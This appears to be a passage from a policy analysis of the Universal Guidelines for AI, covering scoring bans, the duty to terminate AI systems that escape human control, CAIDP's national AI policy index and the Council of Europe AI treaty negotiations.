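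Rotenberg's two roles gave the Guidelines a route into the OECD, but they also mean he is not an independent judge of the Guidelines' importance. He was assessing his own work when he said in the same interview that they might be "one of the most important frameworks going forward".

### Bans on scoring

Governments have taken up the idea of banning scoring more than any other distinctive part of the Guidelines. The earliest global example is the non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO adopted in November 2021. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites it as an explicit call to prohibit social scoring and mass surveillance.

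The EU went further with a binding ban. Its AI Act of 2024 prohibits AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to harmful treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban applies to companies as well as public authorities, so it covers more bodies than the Guidelines do. But it depends on how the score is used, whereas the Guidelines would forbid a government from keeping a general-purpose score even if it never used the score against anyone.

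The Guidelines came before the UNESCO and EU texts and share their basic aim, but the wording does not show that officials borrowed from them. Neither ban uses the coalition's terms "unitary" or "general-purpose," and both UNESCO and the EU had an obvious reason to act without the coalition's prompting. China had published plans for a social credit system in 2014, and Western critics had attacked them for years. In April 2019 the European Commission's own expert group listed the scoring of citizens as a serious concern. The coalition's early call may still have helped make a ban seem reasonable.

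The OECD, where Rotenberg had the most direct access, did not include a ban on scoring in its 2019 AI principles or in the 2024 revision.

### Duties to shut systems down

The termination duty has had less success with governments. UNESCO's members agreed that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility, but this is mainly a principle about who is accountable for a system's decisions. Under the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. This requirement does not apply yet, and it does not specify when they must stop a system.

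The OECD came closer in its 2024 revision, which added that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. These triggers are broader than a loss of human control and can apply earlier. But the duty is weaker, because an organisation could have such a mechanism and choose not to use it.

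The Guidelines may have influenced this passage. Rotenberg has stayed involved in the OECD's work, and his profile on its AI policy site lists him in an expert group on AI, data and privacy. But the OECD does not mention the Guidelines in the recommendation, and by 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, many other people were also warning about systems that humans could not control.

In September 2026, a group of national leaders directly addressed human control of AI in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by the next day. Finland's published list included neither the United States nor China.

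The leaders declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", which is close to the assumption behind the Guidelines' termination duty. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts. The testing request resembles the Guidelines' fifth principle, though testing before release is a standard safety measure in many industries. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. They did not mention the Guidelines or ask anyone to shut down a system that had escaped control.

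The clearest borrowing is by another civil society campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025 and run it. They want governments to agree on what AI must never do or be used for. One of their examples is a "termination principle", which they describe as "based on the Universal Guidelines for AI".

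This shows that the idea has survived and that other groups credit the coalition for it. It is weaker evidence of wider influence, since Rotenberg himself signed the call and the organisers do not endorse any particular red line. They also list the Guidelines as an example of "scientific consensus", which overstates the agreement, since hundreds of experts signed the text but many others would dispute its legal and political claims.

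The organisers also changed the principle so that it would prohibit anyone from developing a system that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control of it. Developers would therefore have to provide an off switch in advance. In this respect the new version is better than the 2018 duty, which applies only after control is lost.

### Criticism at five years

Rotenberg's later group, CAIDP, held an anniversary event for the Guidelines in Washington on 5 October 2023. It invited papers on their future, and several contributors argued for changes. Niharika Gujela and Jens Meijen proposed a new "public good obligation" to deal with AI's environmental and informational risks (programme, CAIDP, *Universal Guidelines for AI*, 2023). Brian Zhou and Arik Karim wanted an update for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Heramb Podar argued that the Guidelines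 had a "blind spot" about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. CAIDP gave awards to all three papers, with first place going to Gujela and Meijen and the other two sharing third (award list, *Universal Guidelines for AI*).

The environmental criticism is hard to answer, because none of the twelve principles mentions energy, water or emissions. An institution could count them among a system's "risks" before deploying it, but the Guidelines define their concern as systems that affect people's rights.

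Rotenberg had partly conceded the point about generative AI in his interview that July. He was not sure the drafters had been aware of the technology, but he thought the principles on accuracy, fairness and the origin of data still applied. His answer is reasonable for a chatbot that produces false statements about someone, but less so for systems that make no decisions about people, since several of the principles are about decisions.

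He had already answered the worry about existential risk. If humans lost control of a system, he said, whoever had deployed it had "an affirmative obligation to take it down", and the drafters had thought this "very straightforward". He was right that the Guidelines address loss of control, and few policy texts in 2018 did so as directly. But Podar's concern is broader, because people could also cause a catastrophe with a system they fully controlled, for example by using it to design a weapon.

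In *Bridging the intention-action gap in the Universal Guidelines on AI* (2023), Abhishek Gupta praised the Guidelines as comprehensive and wrote that many later initiatives had borrowed from them. He also pointed out that they dated from the early days of work on responsible AI. The gap between intention and action is the most serious problem with the Guidelines' termination duty.

### What the termination duty lacks

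The guidelines give no test for deciding when human control is "no longer possible". Rotenberg and Kisselburgh acknowledged this difficulty in comments to the National Science Foundation, signed three days after the launch. They wrote that researchers still needed to develop tools to determine "loss of autonomy" and to work out how much autonomy was appropriate in each setting.

The same comments made the duty less clear. Rotenberg and Kisselburgh applied it to decision-making systems found to be "unfair, invalid, or discriminatory", such as a biased hiring algorithm. An employer may have good reason to scrap that algorithm, but can still switch it off. A test for discrimination would be of little use for detecting a system that evades its operators.

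The article on the OECD's site argues that a red line works only if it is precise enough for regulators to test whether a system will cross it, and that developers should have to prove in advance that theirs will not. It concedes that developers of many current language models probably could not do so. Even a well-run company would struggle to meet the termination duty if it had let others download its model, because it could not shut down their copies.

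The Guidelines also leave it to the institution that runs an AI system to decide whether it has lost control of the system, and a company that earns money from the system has an incentive to believe it can regain control. The independent evaluators that national leaders called for in 2026 could provide a second opinion, but the leaders did not propose giving them the power to order a shutdown.

There is also no penalty for breaking the Guidelines, because they have no legal force. The best defence is that the drafters wanted governments to adopt the principles in national law, where legislators would normally supply definitions, regulators and fines. The EU did this for scoring, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

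The EU AI Act also contains the nearest equivalent to the Guidelines' rule on systems that escape control. The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, and can fine it for refusing. The Act therefore has an enforcer, which the Guidelines lack, but the Commission has to notice the problem first, whereas the Guidelines would oblige the company to act without waiting for an order.

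## How did the Center for AI and Digital Policy carry the model on?

Rotenberg left EPIC in 2020 and founded CAIDP the same year. It was at first attached to the Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, according to a list of official observers in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. CAIDP later incorporated in Washington and gained charitable tax status in December 2021.

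Rotenberg is executive director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), and Merve Hickok is its president and policy director. The board includes Lorraine Kisselburgh, who helped draft the Universal Guidelines, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. CAIDP lists 14 people as staff, five of them teaching fellows.

CAIDP kept much of the Public Voice coalition's method. Its first listed goal is to promote the Universal Guidelines. CAIDP also seeks observer seats in official bodies, continues the campaign against facial surveillance, and joins other NGOs in statements timed to official meetings. Its website has a "Public Voice" heading, but nine of the ten pages under it concern US government bodies, and the tenth covers CAIDP's campaign on an international AI treaty.

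In March 2023, CAIDP also turned to a regulator with enforcement powers, asking the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI. The agency opened an investigation that summer.

CAIDP added policy clinics, which are semester-long courses in AI policy. People from more than 60 countries had completed one by July 2023. Hickok told the Carnegie Council that many participants came from places where such training was unavailable or unaffordable. Participants also help research CAIDP's yearly index of national AI policies. A researcher in Nairobi, for example, can now help write the assessment of Kenya instead of only signing a text from Washington. This partly answers the old complaint about American dominance, though CAIDP still chooses what the index measures.

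### How the index works

CAIDP published the first edition of its index, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, in 2021. The index covered 30 countries then and 80 by 2025. The researchers score each country on 12 metrics, using public documents and evidence of what the government actually does. They rank the countries by score and sort them into five tiers.

Some metrics are easy to check, such as whether a government has endorsed the OECD AI Principles or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but others require more judgement, such as whether it has put those commitments into practice. Hickok said that this follow-through was one of the biggest differences between the top tier and the rest. A government might endorse human rights and then use predictive policing or mass surveillance.

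Metric 5 is the closest to the Public Voice's original purpose. It measures whether a country gives people meaningful opportunities to take part in making AI policy. In *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, a presentation of the latest index, Rotenberg (2026) says that countries that exclude civil society cannot reach Tier I.

The United States shows how CAIDP applies this standard. In the first edition, CAIDP gave the country low scores for transparency because the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, had met behind closed doors. CAIDP's method counts public participation and access to policy documents as part of transparency. Hickok said that things improved the following year, when the government held public consultations. By 2023 she was again objecting to private meetings with chief executives and closed briefings for senators. CAIDP can therefore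 use the standard to record improvement as well as decline, but it has to judge how to weigh closed briefings against public consultations.

Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom led the rankings in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). CAIDP found near-global agreement on principles such as fairness and transparency, but slow progress in enforcing them. Yoder and Randolph, who both work at CAIDP, reported in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (2025) that 64% of countries with meaningful AI policies were outside Europe and North America. This is evidence against the idea that only rich Western countries govern AI, though the percentage depends on which 80 countries CAIDP studied and what it counted as meaningful.

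The 2026 edition covers 90 countries, and almost 1,500 people contributed to it. Rotenberg described the main finding as a growing tension between international rules and national control. CAIDP moved the United States down to Tier III, the middle of five tiers, citing its retreat from international commitments and its repeal of earlier AI safeguards. In *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, which appears to be about the same index, Whitford (2026) suggested that state laws might have kept the country from falling further.

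### Grading the governments it lobbies

The index gives CAIDP a consistent basis for criticising a government one year and praising it the next. Rotenberg himself described it as "very influential" in his discussions with EU officials. He also said it allowed CAIDP to fault democracies that make policy in secret and credit undemocratic governments that adopt safeguards. A government that dislikes its grade can at least see which standards CAIDP applied. The donors CAIDP names are individuals and foundations, not the governments it grades.

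CAIDP scores governments partly on whether they do what it lobbies them to do. One of the 12 metrics is whether a country has endorsed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which CAIDP campaigns for. A country can therefore rise in the index by agreeing with CAIDP, and a reader who thinks the treaty is weak has no reason to count this as progress. CAIDP also revises the metrics as international bodies adopt new texts, and has added UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the data protection regulators' resolutions on facial recognition and generative AI. This keeps the index current, but a country's score may change between editions even if its policies stay the same.

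Some of the praise for the index has a similar problem, because it comes from officials at organisations whose agreements earn countries points. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, called the index "a trusted global reference", and a senior UNESCO official called it "an essential tool".

The index is still useful as a large, heavily footnoted collection of checkable facts about national policy, but its rankings deserve more caution. In his presentation, for instance, Rotenberg listed an AI bill "in progress" among Canada's strengths but acknowledged on another slide that the bill had failed in 2024.

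### The closed drafting group

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its AI treaty has been the main test of whether CAIDP could get civil society included in negotiations, and the early signs were good. According to Hoxtell's (2025) independent study of the treaty, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a preparatory committee worked on the idea from 2019 to 2021, and NGOs could speak at its meetings, submit written proposals and join its working groups. CAIDP was among the observers in 2020 and 2021, though only member states had formal power to decide.

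A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty's text. That September it gave the drafting to a smaller group open only to potential parties. Observers could still attend the committee's plenary meetings but not the drafting sessions.

Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reported that the United States had requested the closed group to keep countries' positions private. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that the committee had never formally agreed to this, and that the secretariat had recorded a decision anyway under American pressure. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), however, the committee had made the decision in September. The dispute lost most of its practical importance in January 2023, when the committee openly reconsidered the matter.

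CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis, the Istanbul Bar Association and the Council of Europe's own conference of NGOs had written to the committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asking to join the drafting group or at least to observe its work. At the January plenary they repeated only the second request, for "passive participation". Delegations from four member states, which the committee did not name, supported closer observation.

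Schneider replied that the Council of Europe valued openness, but that not every step of a negotiation had to be open to everyone. NGOs had already helped shape the preparatory work. He also proposed holding a plenary before and after each drafting session. Observers could suggest wording beforehand, and within days of the session they would receive the new text with reasons for the changes and could comment again.

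The committee noted the NGOs' concerns, endorsed Schneider's plan and kept the drafting group closed. At the same meeting it admitted four more organisations as observers, including BEUC.

CAIDP protested within days. In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Hickok, Rotenberg and Karine Caunes argued that the decision contradicted the committee's terms of reference. They blamed the precedent of the 2001 Cybercrime Convention, which governments had negotiated with police cooperation in mind. They wrote that the Council of Europe had updated its privacy convention much more openly and that civil society had helped shape the result. They also complained that the European Commission had slowed the talks to protect its own AI Act, and that many delegates were now economic officials rather than human rights experts.

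The argument from the terms of reference is weaker than it sounds, because the committee had to strengthen the "meaningful participation of civil society in its work" only "where relevant". That wording does not guarantee civil society a place in every meeting. The term "black box" was also too strong, because the committee published drafts in February, July and December 2023.

The privacy convention is a better argument. If CAIDP's account is right, the Council of Europe had already negotiated a treaty on technology and rights with NGOs taking part, so Schneider's appeal to "long-established practices" could support either side.

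The best argument for closed talks is that governments compromise more easily in private, since they may find it embarrassing to retreat from a position they have announced to voters. The Council of Europe also wanted the United States to sign, and a treaty without it would cover far fewer of the leading AI companies. Schneider's procedure still put campaigners at a serious disadvantage. They received the drafts and the reasons for changes, which is roughly what CSISAC gets at the OECD, but they could not watch the bargaining to learn which government had asked for what. That made it hard for them to put pressure on the government blocking a clause.

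Hoxtell concluded that the restrictions weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy, but they do not seem to have hurt countries' standing in CAIDP's index. The Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom all belonged to the committee that kept the drafting closed, and were in Tier I in 2026. Some of them may have been among the four that supported the NGOs, but a more likely explanation is that Metric 5 covers how a government makes policy at home, not how it behaves in treaty talks.

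### What the NGOs asked for, and what they got

Shut out of the drafting, CAIDP and its allies went back to joint statements. Seven signatories set out their demands in Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), issued on 28 January, four days before the next plenary. Eleven organisations signed *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023) that July, just before the committee published a new draft. CAIDP was also one of four groups behind a later open letter against exemptions for companies and national security, according to DARE network's *Open letter to Council of Europe's AI Convention negotiators*.

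The Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. The table compares the main demands with the outcome, as described in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

| What the NGOs wanted | What the treaty does |
|---|---|
| The same coverage for companies and public bodies, with no blanket exemptions | Covers both, but lets each government choose between applying the treaty's rules to companies directly and taking "other measures" |
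| No exemption for national security or defence | Leaves out national defence, and does not require governments to apply the treaty to national security work, though that work must respect international law |
| Bans on systems that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights | Requires governments to assess whether they need a ban or moratorium, but bans no specific use |
| Effective remedies for people harmed | Requires legal remedies and procedural safeguards |
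| Independent oversight | Requires an independent oversight body in each country, and creates a conference of the parties to follow up |

The NGOs did well on remedies and oversight but lost on national security. In January 2023 they wanted the treaty to ban certain systems, but by July they were asking only that each country provide for bans where it considered them appropriate. The final text is close to the July request, although the governments may have reached it on their own.

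They also asked negotiators not to reduce established rights to "principles", and to put international human rights law above national law. These demands conflicted with what the most powerful negotiators wanted. According to Hoxtell, the United States favoured high-level principles, while the European Commission and many EU governments preferred a flexible treaty with many members to a stricter one with few. The EU could accept a flexible treaty because its own AI Act would apply in any case.

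Rotenberg has said that NGOs "successfully fought" to keep companies within the treaty's scope. His claim has some merit, since the United States had pushed for rules that covered only public uses of AI and the final text mentions private ones. But the EU also had reasons to resist exempting companies, which its own law already regulated. The victory is also incomplete. Hoxtell described most private sector activity as exempt, because a government can choose its own measures to meet its obligations.

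### The ratification campaign

In 2011 CSISAC refused to endorse an OECD text because of a few objectionable passages. CAIDP, by contrast, began urging countries to sign and ratify the Strasbourg treaty even though it fell short of several of CAIDP's demands.

This is a defensible choice. Unlike the OECD principles, the treaty is legally binding on countries that ratify it, and a government can apply it more strictly than the text requires. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, asked governments to do this when they ratify, by applying the treaty fully to companies. But CAIDP's public appeal, *Endorse the AI Treaty!*, asks supporters only to urge countries to sign and ratify "as soon as possible". A government could do so and still choose the weakest option for companies.

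The choice is already producing different results. When Ukraine signed in May 2025, it declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" for private companies. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to such companies through the AI Act, according to *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl.

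The campaign has had more success with signatures than with ratifications. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). A month earlier, Rotenberg had counted 45 countries, probably because he included the EU's 27 members separately, while the Council of Europe counts the EU once. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch database listed no other ratification by September.

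The treaty is therefore not yet in force, although Yoder and Randolph wrote in 2025 that it was. It takes effect three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark global AI treaty*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

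The United States signed the treaty in September 2024, but Rotenberg now lists it among the international efforts the Trump administration has withdrawn from. The negotiators had accepted a closed process and looser rules for companies partly to persuade the United States to join. If it never ratifies, the other countries will have gained very little from those concessions.

In 2025, CAIDP's priorities for international advocacy included worldwide adoption of the treaty, bans on AI systems that violate human rights, and a duty to shut down systems that escape human control. It also asked for a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights and worked with other groups to defend the AI Act's protections while the EU wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI.

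In May 2026, Rotenberg took the treaty campaign to a conference at the Ivey Business School in Toronto. He praised Canada as a Tier I country and then recommended that it ratify the treaty, which it had signed in February 2025. CAIDP hopes to use the index this way, starting with a country's grade and then making a specific request. But Canada already had the top grade without ratifying, so CAIDP had little to offer it in return for ratification.
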